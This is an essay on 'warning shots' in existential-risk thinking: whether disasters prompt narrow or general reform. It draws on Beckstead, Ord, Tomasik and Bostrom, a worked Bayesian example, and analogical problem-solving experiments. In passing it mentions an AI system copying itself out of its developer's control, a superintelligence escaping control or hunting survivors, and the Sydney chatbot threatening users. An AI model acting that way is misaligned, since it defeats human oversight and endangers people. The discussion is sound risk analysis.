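# Warning shots and existential risk: how closely must a disaster match a future danger to bring relevant reform?

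## What a warning shot is, and what it means for a lesson to be specific

In the literature on risks to humanity's survival, a warning shot is a catastrophe that humanity survives and that makes it prepare better for a worse one. Writers use the idea to ask whether a terrible pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange might make the long-run future safer by frightening governments into action. The answer depends in large part on how specific the lesson is. A town that floods can build a higher levee, or it can review everything that might cut off its water, power and hospital, and only the wider review will help much in an earthquake. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project argued that societies mostly take the narrow lesson. A pandemic may prompt them to prepare for pandemics, but it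 does little to make them prepare for nuclear war.

### Existential risk and the two levels of catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, a definition close to the one Nick Bostrom gave in *Existential Risks* (2002). The second part covers disasters that humanity survives. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, from which advanced civilisation never re-emerges.

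People usually learn to manage a hazard by trial and error. Epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents recur, and people learn something from each one that helps with the next. Bostrom pointed out that this cannot work for existential risks, since nobody gets a second try. People can learn about such a catastrophe only from argument or from lesser events. Suitable lesser events occasionally exist. For example, small meteor strikes help scientists estimate the odds of a species-destroying one. But Bostrom thought that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent at all. People must then reason from events that only partly resemble the danger, so the degree of resemblance matters.

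Beckstead distinguished level 1 events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from level 2 events, which end in human extinction. He avoided the word "existential" because a level 1 event might or might not be an existential catastrophe, depending on whether civilisation recovers, which is very hard to predict. He also found essentially no precedent for a level 1 event. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people and the Second World War 40 to 85 million. On his list only the Black Death, at 75 to 200 million, comes near the threshold, and it struck medieval societies. Almost every historical case is therefore smaller than the event this debate is about, and it is by no means clear that conclusions from floods, oil spills and ordinary epidemics apply to a level 1 event.

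### Strict and loose uses of the term

*Warning shot*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the strict definition. A warning shot is a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by making people more worried about later catastrophes. The entry uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern about an existential risk, whether or not it causes harm, so a persuasive book would qualify. A "fire alarm" is a warning sign that creates common knowledge of the danger. Everyone knows of the danger and knows that others know, so nobody need feel foolish for reacting.

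Hardly anyone keeps to this vocabulary, according to the entry itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to build artificial general intelligence, applies "warning shot" to any limited disaster short of an existential one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies the term to an AI emergency, and its research questions include how to stage controlled scenarios that would serve as convincing warning shots. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists mass unemployment, whistleblowing by laboratory employees, and the discovery of an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control. The essay *Warning shots* departs furthest from the vocabulary, with the launch of Sputnik and some of the writer's own worrying health figures as its examples.

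The pseudonymous writer Gwern takes the opposite view. In a comment that a reader quoted beneath Holly Elmore's essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, he argues that nothing bad happens in a warning shot, because otherwise people would call it a disaster. By this definition, every warning shot is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some observers saw an early sign of dangerous AI, while others saw a funny bug that a patch would fix. He concludes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

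I find this objection hard to escape even for the strict definition.

The most useful definition of a warning shot is a catastrophe, short of the worst, that lowers existential risk by raising concern about later catastrophes. This relaxes the requirement on the event's size but still requires that it reduce risk. Smaller or harmless alarms are warning signs. Warning shots therefore reduce existential risk by definition, and a catastrophe that taught nobody anything was not a warning shot. A more sensible question is how often a candidate event turns out to be a warning shot, and for which dangers.

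Political scientists had the same difficulty with a related term, "focusing event". John Kingdon, in a 1984 book on how issues reach the United States government's agenda, used it for crises, disasters, powerful symbols or personal experiences that draw attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term. His definition, as reported in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), covers events that are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal possible harm, concentrate that harm on a particular place or community, and become known to the public and policy makers at almost the same time. Birkland called these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

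An event can be a focusing event without being a warning shot, or the other way around. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but it had nothing to do with human extinction. DeLeo and colleagues show that COVID-19 does not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it was neither sudden nor geographically concentrated, and experts had expected something like it. It still had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the press.

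### Four dimensions of fit

Fit is how closely a past event resembles a future danger. It has four dimensions, which can vary independently:

- the kind of hazard, such as a virus, a weapon or a computer system;
- the causal mechanism, that is, the steps by which the harm comes about;
- the institution that failed to prevent or contain it;
- the severity.

The 1918 influenza, which is Beckstead's own example, shows how much turns on the danger one compares it with.

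| Dimension | 1918 influenza | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Contagious virus | Contagious pathogen: close fit | Blast, fire, radiation, perhaps nuclear winter: no fit |
| Mechanism | Natural emergence, then spread between people | Design and release by people, then similar spread: half a fit | Launch by a government, deliberate or mistaken: no fit |
| Failed institution | Health authorities and hospitals | The same, but before them laboratories and whoever oversees research: partial fit | Military command and diplomacy: hardly any fit |
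| Severity | 50–100 million deaths, 3–5% of humanity | Anything up to extinction: potentially a huge gap | Most likely short of extinction, but far above 1918: also a large gap |

The 1918 influenza is an imperfect match even for an engineered pandemic, the danger it seems to resemble most. In 2002, Bostrom described the danger of unintentionally creating a deadly virus. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice had produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half the vaccinated ones, and the work soon appeared in the open literature. A health ministry could learn a lot from 1918 about slowing an outbreak but very little about preventing someone from creating one, and nothing about 1918 would lead it to think about what journals publish.

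The two dangers do not differ much in severity. Both could be far worse than the 1918 influenza, whose deaths barely show on a graph of world population, as Bostrom (2013) observed in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If the influenza is a poor warning about nuclear war, it is because of the other three dimensions. People disagree about how much each of these matters. A commenter on Beckstead's essay thought that a catastrophe caused by failed international coordination might prepare the world for quite different coordination problems, which would make the institution more important than the hazard.

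Fit in this sense is a fact about two events, and people may misjudge it when they draw a lesson. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes an imagined case in which an AI system kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and news coverage turns to the country's ailing medical equipment. The event fits the danger of uncontrolled AI very closely, but the public draws a lesson about hospital maintenance.

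### To a worse event, or to a different one

People may apply the lesson of one disaster to a worse disaster of the same kind, as from the 1918 influenza to a deadlier influenza, or to a different kind of hazard, as from influenza to nuclear war. The two are easily confused. Beckstead allowed that the first may well happen, since people often invoke 1918 when they argue for biosecurity. His doubts were about whether lessons carry over to a different kind of hazard.

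The upward step, to a larger disaster of the same kind, can fail because a much larger event can knock out the things a plan relies on. A health service that copes with a regional outbreak by borrowing nurses from elsewhere can't do so once every region is sick, so more of the same preparation may not be enough. The sideways step, to a different kind of disaster, fails when a protection works only against the original danger, as a vaccine does against a disease but not a missile. General capacity might carry over, such as reserve food, working communications and a government that can still make decisions. Building on such capacities is called all-hazards planning. Most dangers of real interest require both steps at once. An engineered pandemic, for example, would be worse than the 1918 pandemic and would also begin in a different way.

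### Three questions

Discussions of warning shots tend to run together three separate questions:

1. Does concern spread from the event to another danger?
2. Does any reform follow?
3. Would the reform reduce the future danger?

A disaster can raise concern without producing reform, and reform can follow without improving safety. School shootings hold public attention in the United States but, as DeLeo and colleagues note, do not often lead to policy change, partly because rival advocates promote their own versions of the problem. A new law is not evidence that anybody learned anything, since many laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes, with no assessment of whether those programmes work.

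Reforms can also improve safety against dangers that their supporters never considered. Suppose a government fears another natural pandemic and pays for better air filtration in public buildings and for wastewater monitoring. These measures can work against an engineered pathogen too, even if no legislator ever thought of one. The reform would seem narrow to someone who read only the parliamentary debates, but its coverage is fairly broad. A reform's effect on risk depends on the threats it covers, whatever its supporters had in mind.

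### The possible outcomes, and what would count as evidence

A candidate event can have four outcomes. The first is no reform. The second is an overspecific reaction, a reform that covers only the kind of event that just happened and leaves comparable dangers untouched. The third is a generalised response, which also covers dangers unlike the event that prompted it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how a response to an emergency could do this and address "the whole risk landscape". The fourth is a harmful reform, which leaves people more exposed than before.

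There are serious arguments for expecting a disaster to lead to harmful reform in some cases. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a limited AI disaster accelerates the race if the competitors hold certain beliefs about themselves and their rivals. It slows the race only if it is severe enough to bring in measures, such as liability, that change what the competitors stand to gain. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a different route, in which a pandemic that someone created with AI assistance could become a reason to develop AI faster for biodefence. That might be a good reform for pandemics and a bad one for AI, so one has to name the danger before judging whether the reform is harmful.

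No single kind of evidence bears equally well on all three questions. Experiments and surveys can show whether concern spreads, but their results can be hard to interpret. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* gives a second-hand account of a study in which sceptics about AI risk considered escalating disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. Such disasters would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%. This small rise could mean that the disasters would barely worry them or, as the post notes, that they would be very worried but would expect governments to respond firmly enough to keep the remaining danger small.

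Statistical studies are better suited to the question of reform, provided they measure reform, but many measure attention instead. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the focusing events he studied changed the dominant issues on the agenda of their policy field. In a conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) acknowledged that his early models tracked the size of the agenda and largely left out what people said about the event. Such a count can show that Congress talked more after an earthquake without showing whether it discussed only earthquakes.

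Case histories provide better evidence about what a reform contains, because a historian can read the statute and see which hazards it covers. They provide weaker evidence about how often disasters lead to reform, because authors tend to pick disasters that changed something. Nobody can directly observe whether a reform would reduce an existential risk, since the catastrophe has not happened, and if it did, it would be too late to improve the reform. The best substitute is evidence of how the reform worked in later, lesser emergencies, combined with an argument about whether it would still work in a much more severe one.

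## The argument that reactions are overspecific, and the replies

Beckstead's essay for GiveWell argues that funders should work on both level 1 and level 2 events, which he called a "dual focus". The alternative, a "level 2 focus", puts almost all the effort into preventing extinction. Beckstead associated it with two research institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and with many effective altruists who care most about the very distant future. His claim about narrow lessons comes near the end of the essay, in reply to one of three objections he had heard in conversation.

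### Why work on disasters that humanity would survive

The level 2 focus rests on two premises. One is that the value of all future generations outweighs any other moral consideration. The other is that humanity would eventually recover from any disaster that left survivors, so its distant future would look much the same as if nothing had happened. Beckstead granted the first premise and argued against the second.

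Beckstead argued that for nearly every hazard he knew of, a level 1 event is far more likely than a level 2 event. For instance, a nuclear war that wrecks global civilisation is more likely than one whose nuclear winter kills everybody. There is also some chance, which he called highly uncertain, that civilisation would never fully recover from a level 1 event. His argument multiplies these two probabilities, and he guessed that the total threats to the long-run future from level 1 and level 2 events were roughly comparable. They would be equal if, to use invented numbers that are not Beckstead's, level 1 events were twenty times as likely as level 2 events and one in twenty did permanent damage. He made a possible exception for advanced AI, quoting Luke Muehlhauser's explanation that people in well-stocked bunkers could probably outlast a war or a plague, whereas a hostile superintelligence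 could go looking for them.

Beckstead's general reason for thinking recovery might fail was ignorance. The scientific and social progress of the last few centuries has no parallel, historians disagree about what caused it, and nobody has seen it undergo a shock of this size. He compared humanity to someone who has hardly ever kept a sapling and must guess whether one will still become a great redwood after losing 40% of its branches. More specifically, he thought a disaster might kill the scientists who carry the unwritten skills of research, shift power towards authoritarian states, or bring back war between great powers. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War. A similar programme with better technology could do far more harm, and in this way a level 1 event could lead to a level 2 event.

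The warning-shot objection leaves all of this in place and adds an opposing effect. If civilisation survives the level 1 event, the shock may cause it to prepare properly for level 2 events. Preventing level 1 events would then do less for the long-run future than Beckstead supposed, and could in principle even harm it.

### A narrow benefit at an extreme price

In the GiveWell essay, Beckstead answers that the 1918 influenza was a warning about pandemics but hardly about nuclear weapons, and that he saw no clear reason to expect a deadlier pandemic to be different. He adds that if a level 1 event carries the dangers he had described, it is "an extremely high price to pay" for a greater willingness to prepare for a level 2 event of the same type.

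The two parts depend on each other, because a reaction limited to one kind of disaster can remove only the risk from that kind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a terrible pandemic has a 5% chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Suppose also that the risk of extinction from all later causes is 10%, and that worse pandemics account for 2 of those 10 percentage points. If survivors learned only about pandemics, even eliminating that risk would remove only about 2 points, compared with the 5 points of risk from the first pandemic. They would roughly break even only if the shock led them to halve every risk, including the risks from war and new technology.

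It does not settle the matter by itself. If the chance of permanent ruin were 1% instead of 5%, even the narrow lesson would do more good than harm. The ceiling also rises with one hazard's share of the total risk. Someone who thinks a single hazard accounts for 8 of the 10 points has much less reason to mind a lesson confined to that hazard.

The benefit may fall below even this ceiling. Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, observed that the relevant institutions mostly give no extra priority to the extinction-level version of a danger. He thought that nuclear winter and the most extreme climate scenarios had almost no scientific literature. Beckstead replied that level 1 events were on the whole about as neglected, though he agreed that nuclear winter got little discussion compared with the rest of nuclear weapons policy. If Shulman is right, survivors of a level 1 pandemic might prepare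 thoroughly for another of the same size but hardly at all for a worse one.

Another commenter, Colin Rust, questioned how much harm such a disaster would do. The Black Death is usually thought to have improved life for the peasants of western Europe who survived it, since wages rose and serfdom weakened. Those gains came from a shortage of labour, so they are not evidence that anyone learned from the plague. Beckstead answered that the plague struck before rapid progress began and so could not have interrupted it. This is a fair reply, but it weakens any confident estimate, including his own, because it leaves no modern event of the right size to reason from.

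Beckstead's claim that people take narrow lessons from disasters is plausible, but in his essay it is an informed guess with very little evidence behind it. He gave one comparison, and he acknowledged that his overall judgement would be hard to justify formally and that he had not fully explained it. The comparison, between influenza and nuclear war, also favours his claim because the two have almost nothing in common. People might still apply the lessons of one disaster to another that resembles it more closely. A great volcanic eruption and a nuclear war, for example, could both darken the sky and ruin harvests, and a government that had lived through the eruption might well store food that would help in a nuclear war.

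### Would a failure of coordination teach coordination?

Sören Mindermann raised the most direct objection to that guess four days after GiveWell published the essay. He wrote that many of the other great dangers are probably global coordination problems, unlike the 1918 influenza. He thought a level 1 event caused by a failure of coordination would be more likely to inoculate society against later failures of that kind.

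Beckstead had grouped disasters by hazard, so that people learn about pandemics from pandemics. Mindermann in effect changed what counts as "the same type" by grouping disasters according to what went wrong. If states fight a ruinous war because neither side could trust the other to disarm, the survivors might conclude that they need inspectors and binding treaties, which are also useful for controlling pathogens and AI systems.

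Beckstead replied about two weeks later that his intuition was still that any inoculation would be specific to the issue. He said that coordination failures had probably played a major role in many devastating wars, but that those wars seemed unlikely to have done much to protect society against the coordination problems of climate change.

The example is a good test of whether the lesson of a repeated and terrible failure spread, but it isn't decisive, because states at war and states burning coal fail to coordinate in different ways. A government can often avoid a war by convincing one or two rivals that it will not attack. To limit warming, nearly every large economy must bear costs that each is tempted to leave to the others. Someone who learned a great deal from the first problem might still be unable to solve the second. Mindermann's claim could then hold for dangers whose coordination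 problem resembles the one that caused the disaster, such as two rival states racing to build a weapon. The United Nations also complicates the example, because governments founded it in response to a war, without the climate in mind, and later negotiated over the climate through it. Those negotiations have gone slowly, but governments already had an institution to hold them in.

Their disagreement is factual, but neither man offered data. If Mindermann is right, countries that have suffered from failed cooperation on one issue should afterwards cooperate better on unrelated issues, even where no existing body makes it easy. If Beckstead is right, they should improve only on the first issue.

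Mindermann also suggested that a level 1 event might delay dangerous technology by centuries, and that institutions might mature in the meantime. People who doubt that institutions will be ready for advanced AI could even see such a delay as the only route to a good outcome. Beckstead accepted that a delay might give people and institutions more time to improve, but he did not think a catastrophe would slow technology more than it slowed social progress. He guessed that civilisation was on course to be reasonably well prepared, which made him uneasy about "rocking the boat". The value of a warning shot depends in part on how things would go without one, so readers who are more pessimistic than Beckstead about the present course have less reason to worry about disrupting it.

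### Inoculation and the slippery slope

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering in the far future, had discussed the idea of inoculation before Mindermann, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). He defined it as accepting some short-term harm to improve long-term outcomes. His political example is the founding of the United Nations after the Second World War to try to prevent another such conflict.

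Tomasik countered the inoculation argument with a slippery-slope argument, that a little of something now tends to bring more of it later. He argued that wars usually cause more wars. The Second World War, he said, would not have happened without the First, and each side in a cycle of retaliation believes that the other began it. He thought slippery-slope arguments were generally stronger than inoculation arguments, with exceptions such as biological immune systems.

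The slippery slope argument is a harder challenge to warning shots than Beckstead's, because even an overspecific lesson is a small gain. On the slippery slope, a disaster makes the next one more likely, and it may make other kinds of disaster more likely too. Tomasik observed that states had always developed nuclear weapons because of international conflict. The Second World War produced the Manhattan Project, conflict with China led to India's bomb, and the settlement after the Indo-Pakistani War of 1971 spurred Pakistan's programme. The lesson each government drew from danger was to acquire a more dangerous weapon. He feared that a catastrophe that made war more likely would similarly hasten a reckless race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human abilities in all areas.

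The same disaster can produce both inoculation and a slippery slope. The First World War led both to the League of Nations and to the grievances behind the Second, so historians need to count both to judge its overall effect. Tomasik judged that the slippery slope is usually the larger effect, but he supported this with examples rather than a count. Most of his examples involve an enemy to blame and punish. The slippery slope may be weaker after a natural pandemic or a volcanic eruption, when there is less of an enemy to blame.

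Tomasik also considered the opposite possibility, under the heading of silver linings. Hostile groups often unite against a common threat. In the Robbers Cave study of 1954, two feuding groups of boys at a summer camp began to work together once they faced problems that neither could solve alone. Efforts to limit climate change might likewise build cooperative institutions that later help with AI, an effect that one of his correspondents compared to vaccination. Tomasik called this extremely speculative, but it is the only place in the essay where he describes protection spreading to a different danger. In the United Nations example, states learned about war from war, which is consistent with Beckstead's argument.

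Tomasik insisted that nobody should favour a disaster because of such arguments. Even if catastrophes turned out to improve the far future, he wrote, other people care deeply about preventing them, and anyone who wants a better future should look for ways to achieve it that respect that concern.

### The limits of trial and error

Bostrom's argument that existential risks rule out trial and error concerns the last catastrophe, while Beckstead's concerns the smaller ones before it. Bostrom concluded that societies must anticipate new types of threat and be willing to pay for decisive prevention before anything has gone wrong. He also warned that they cannot necessarily rely on institutions, norms and security policies developed in response to other risks. That warning ought to worry Mindermann, because even if a disaster did produce better institutions for coordination, they would be shaped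 by a disaster that people survived.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, also calls for foresight, and opens the book with an event the public could not learn from at the time. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine under depth-charge attack ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer consented. His consent would have been enough on any of the other three submarines in the group, but this one happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. The episode came to light only recently, Ord writes, so for decades this near miss could not change any policy that depended on public pressure.

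In an interview with Andy Fitch for the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Ord said that people lose both data and political will when they cannot use trial and error. Investigators normally study what is left after a failure to work out which parts need improving. Pinning down a probability of about 1%, he said, might take a thousand trials in which the bad outcome happened ten times. He added that voters are more willing to demand change when they can see how bad things have become.

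A long safe record can replace some of the missing data, but only for old dangers. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) note that humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out each century, the probability of surviving this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2000, or less than 2%. The natural risk per century is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500. The same calculation isn't possible for engineered pathogens or advanced AI, which have no long record.

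Political will fades even when there has been an error to learn from. Ord told Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) that trial and error works only while people still feel the sting of the last error, which lasts a couple of election cycles or sometimes a few generations. After that, it is very hard to keep paying for defences. When a once-a-century event recurs, the people who remember the previous one are usually dead. On this view, the reaction to the 1918 pandemic was too short-lived to protect anyone from the next great pandemic, whether or not it was too narrow.

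Together, the arguments leave people with little to learn from except foresight and smaller disasters of the same kind. Nobody survives extinction to learn from it, and if Beckstead is right, people learn little from disasters of other kinds. Nate Soares has since argued from COVID-19 that governments fail to learn even from the smaller disasters. How much this matters depends on whether a hazard comes in a range of sizes, as meteors and epidemics do. A superintelligence that escapes human control might not, or might give no clear sign before it was too late. Overspecific reactions do the most damage in such cases, because the only disasters people can learn from are of other kinds.

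### The case for narrow reform

A government can reform narrowly because it knows most about the disaster it has just suffered, and not only because it lacks imagination. After a flood, it knows where the water came over the wall, which pumps stopped and who was supposed to maintain them, but it has no comparable knowledge of how it would fail in a cyberattack. Ord's point about data is an argument for acting on what the disaster revealed, since a general reform also assumes that the weakness behind the flood would matter in other disasters.

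Narrow reforms are easier to enforce. If every hospital must hold a month's supply of masks, a particular manager knows what to do, and an inspector can count the masks. If a government tells every ministry to become more resilient, each has a reason to wait for the others. If the effort fails, no one will find out until the next disaster, and perhaps not even then, because it will be hard to say what the ministries had promised.

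Narrow reforms are also easier to pass. Beckstead and Ord were writing about existential risks from new technology, not defending narrow reform, but the political obstacles they list explain much of the difference. Measures against such risks are speculative, so people struggle to agree on them. The costs tend to fall on regulators and a few industries, while the benefits are spread widely and are mostly invisible. Beckstead and Ord call this a classic recipe for regulatory failure. A disaster removes part of the problem, but only for one hazard. After a flood, people have seen flood damage on television, but they still haven't seen the damage an engineered pathogen could do. A politician who has the public's attention for only a few months may reasonably choose the reform that can pass.

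Sweeping reforms can themselves do harm. In the interview with Fitch, Ord accepted that institutions built on the premise that they must never fail, even once, could overreach and diminish humanity's potential without anyone recognising it. A badly designed world authority might do much more harm than a badly designed flood wall, which wastes money.

### The case for general reform

The simplest argument on the other side is that the next disaster will probably be different. Bostrom's list of possible extinction events includes a separate category for dangers that nobody has yet imagined, which a narrow reform cannot cover. Karim Jebari (2015), in *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy*, argues that decision theory cannot properly deal with unforeseen events because it works from a fixed list of possible outcomes. He recommends the approach of safety engineers, who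 add barriers that hold across many kinds of failure. His example is a set of isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges with people always inside. These could protect their occupants from many disasters, predicted or not.

Some people don't expect much from this. Beckstead, who had looked into disaster shelters, told Shulman in the GiveWell comments that he had found relatively limited scope for extra effort to improve humanity's chances of recovery. Tomasik raised the problem of moral hazard, in which people who believe they can recover from a catastrophe may do less to avoid one.

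A better argument for general reform, to my mind the best one available, does not need unforeseen dangers at all.

Many dangers share causes, so a reform that weakens one cause reduces several risks. The first chapter of *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a report from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), is titled "Human choices drive risk". Ord gave Fitch the example of war between great powers. Such a war need not threaten humanity's survival directly, but one was the background to the atomic bomb, and the friction that followed drove the nuclear build-up. He guessed that ruling out such wars would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century.

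Different dangers can also need the same response. In *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sepasspour argues that policy often addresses one risk at a time and so misses measures that would help with several. He distinguishes overarching policy from cross-cutting policy. Overarching policy manages the catastrophic risks as a set, for example through a single national risk assessment. Cross-cutting policy works within a field that many of the risks affect, such as health or infrastructure.

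Planning based on familiar events leaves predictable gaps. Boyd and Wilson (2025) examined a draft government briefing on New Zealand's resilience to long-term hazards. They praised its attempt to look ahead, but found that it focused on familiar local natural hazards and left out large-scale nuclear conflict, major volcanic eruptions abroad and bioengineered pandemics.

The two cases partly concern different stages of a disaster. Prevention usually has to be specific, since the people who supervise a virus laboratory have little to teach the people who guard missiles. Food reserves and working communications help after a failure in either place. A government could sensibly combine specific prevention with broad preparation, but money spent on one is not available for the other.

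### A worked example

An invented example helps separate how far concern should spread from which reform is better value for money. Assume that a severe disaster of any given type has a yearly chance of 2% if institutions neglect rare risks and 0.5% if they do not, and that neglect and its absence are equally likely beforehand. Hazard A's chance is also multiplied by either 1.6 or 0.4, again with equal probability, because nobody knows whether A is unusually dangerous. Hazard B has its own unknown multiplier, which is independent of A's and averages 1.

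A has four possible combinations. Before any disaster, each has a probability of 25%, and the average of their yearly chances is 1.25%. When a disaster of type A happens, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities) multiplies each combination's probability by the chance of such a disaster under that combination, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Institutions | A's multiplier | Yearly chance of A | Probability before | Probability after |
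|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect rare risks | 1.6 | 3.2% | 25% | 64% |
| Neglect rare risks | 0.4 | 0.8% | 25% | 16% |
| Do not neglect them | 1.6 | 0.8% | 25% | 16% |
| Do not neglect them | 0.4 | 0.2% | 25% | 4% |

The new estimate for A is 0.64 × 3.2% + 0.16 × 0.8% + 0.16 × 0.8% + 0.04 × 0.2%, or about 2.31%. For B, only the news about institutions matters. The probability that they neglect rare risks has risen from 50% to 80%, so the estimate for B is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 1.70%, up from 1.25%. A disaster of one type should therefore raise concern about an unrelated type, though by less than it raises concern about its own type.

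That result depends entirely on uncertainty about institutions. If people already knew that institutions neglected rare risks, a disaster of type A would raise their estimate of A from 2% to 2.72% but leave B at 2%. If they were 90% sure of it, B would rise only from 1.85% to 1.96%. Someone who already expected the government to be unprepared would learn little about B from the disaster, so a narrow reaction would be rational. Mindermann's hope requires people who are still unsure about the shared weakness and who recognise it when a disaster exposes it.

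If every disaster does equal harm, two measures of equal cost can be compared by how much yearly risk they remove. One halves A and leaves the other hazards unchanged, which removes 1.156 percentage points. The other cuts every hazard by 10%. With *n* hazards, all at 1.70% except A, it removes 0.1 × (2.312 + 1.70 × (*n* − 1)) points. That is 1.08 points with six hazards, slightly less than the narrow measure removes, and 1.25 with seven, so the general measure removes more when there are seven or more hazards.

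Before the disaster the two measures would have tied at five hazards, so the disaster shifts the balance modestly towards the narrow measure. Uncertainty about institutions makes both measures more valuable but does not change which is better, because it raises the estimates for A and B in the same proportion. Only what people learn about A's multiplier favours the narrow measure. How far concern spreads to other hazards therefore does not by itself show whether narrow or general reform is better.

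The result depends most on the assumed 10% cut. If the general measure cut each hazard by 20%, it would do better than narrow reform with four or more hazards. If it had only an even chance of working, its expected cut would be 5% and it would need at least fourteen. The case for narrow reform is strong here because a government can often test whether it has halved A but can rarely tell whether it has cut everything else by a tenth.

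The comparison also assumes that all disasters do equal harm. If there were only two hazards but a disaster of type B did ten times as much harm as one of type A, the general measure would beat halving A. Halving B would be better still, at the same cost, and would beat halving A as long as B's disasters were more than 1.36 times as harmful. Extinction would be worse than any level 1 event by a far larger factor, but its yearly probability is presumably also far below 1.70%, and we cannot estimate that probability from any disaster of type A.

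## Experiments and surveys: whether people carry a lesson from one danger to another

Mindermann's hope is hard to test directly, because experimenters can't stage a catastrophe to see what people learn from it about other dangers. But psychologists have long studied a much simpler version of the question. They show people a problem with its solution, then give them a second problem that looks quite different but has the same solution, and see who makes the connection.

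### A fortress and a tumour

In the best-known experiments of this type, at the University of Michigan, Gick and Holyoak (1980, *Analogical Problem Solving*) gave students a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Few people think of this unaided; in one group, 4 of 50 students (8%) did.

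Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Roads radiate from the fortress, but a large force would set off the mines on them. The general divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at once. The obstacle and the solution are much the same as in the medical problem, though the story has nothing to do with medicine. When the experimenters told 47 students that the story might help, 76% found at least the core of the solution.

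The closeness of the match made a difference. In a second version of the story, the general again sends small groups down every road, but this time to put on an impressive parade for a dictator. The same solution now serves a different problem. Only 49% of the students who read this version solved the puzzle, which is still far more than 8%.

The students in those experiments knew that the story was relevant. Gick and Holyoak then tested whether students would use a story without being told that it was relevant. In what looked like a memory test, students memorised three stories, only one of them useful. After a short break, they tried the tumour puzzle. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students solved it, compared with 3 of 15 without the hint. Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of those three had noticed the likeness. The groups were small, but the gap was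 large, and Bauernschmidt later replicated the advantage of a hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

Forgetting does not explain the gap, since both groups could recall about three-quarters of the story's details. The students who failed remembered the solution but did not see that they could use it.

Already having the puzzle in mind did not help either. In the last of the 1980 experiments, one group memorised only the general's story, which contains the solution, and then tried the puzzle, and 41% solved it without a hint. Another group struggled with the puzzle for ten minutes, memorised the story during a supposed break, and then went back to the puzzle. Only 35% of them found the solution at that point. In the same way, an official who already worries about nuclear war might read a thorough report on a pandemic and see nothing relevant in it.

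### One case or several

People may learn little from a single disaster because, with only one example, they cannot easily tell which features matter. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, tested whether people do better once they have extracted an underlying principle, which psychologists call a schema. Students read about the general and about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a ring of people throw their buckets of water at once. They then wrote down how the two stories were alike. Students who read two stories were more likely to solve the new problem than those who read one, with or without a hint, and those who described the shared principle best were the most likely to succeed.

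*Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) reports five further experiments testing how robust this was. The first three rows below come from Gick and Holyoak's 1980 experiments, and the others from Catrambone and Holyoak. The last column includes everyone who succeeded before or after the hint, except in the second row, where a separate group had the hint from the start.

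| Preparation for the tumour puzzle | Solved without a hint | Solved in all, with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 8% | not tested |
| Three stories memorised, one of them relevant | 20% | 92% |
| One relevant story memorised | 41% | 76% |
| Two relevant stories, not compared | 16% | 74% |
| Two relevant stories, compared | 47% | 68% |
| The same, then half an hour on an unrelated task | 11% | 71% |
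| The same, then a week's delay | 7% | 47% |
| Three relevant stories with guided comparison and a reworded puzzle, then a week's delay | 74% | 91% |

Reading two stories did not help students succeed unprompted unless they also compared the stories. The benefit of comparison disappeared after students spent half an hour on a questionnaire for another experiment. Only 11% of them then succeeded unprompted, about the same as among people who had read no story. Students who waited a week did hardly worse than those who waited half an hour, so Catrambone and Holyoak concluded that the main obstacle was the change of setting, not the passage of time. They conceded that the two are hard to separate, since the setting usually changes as time passes.

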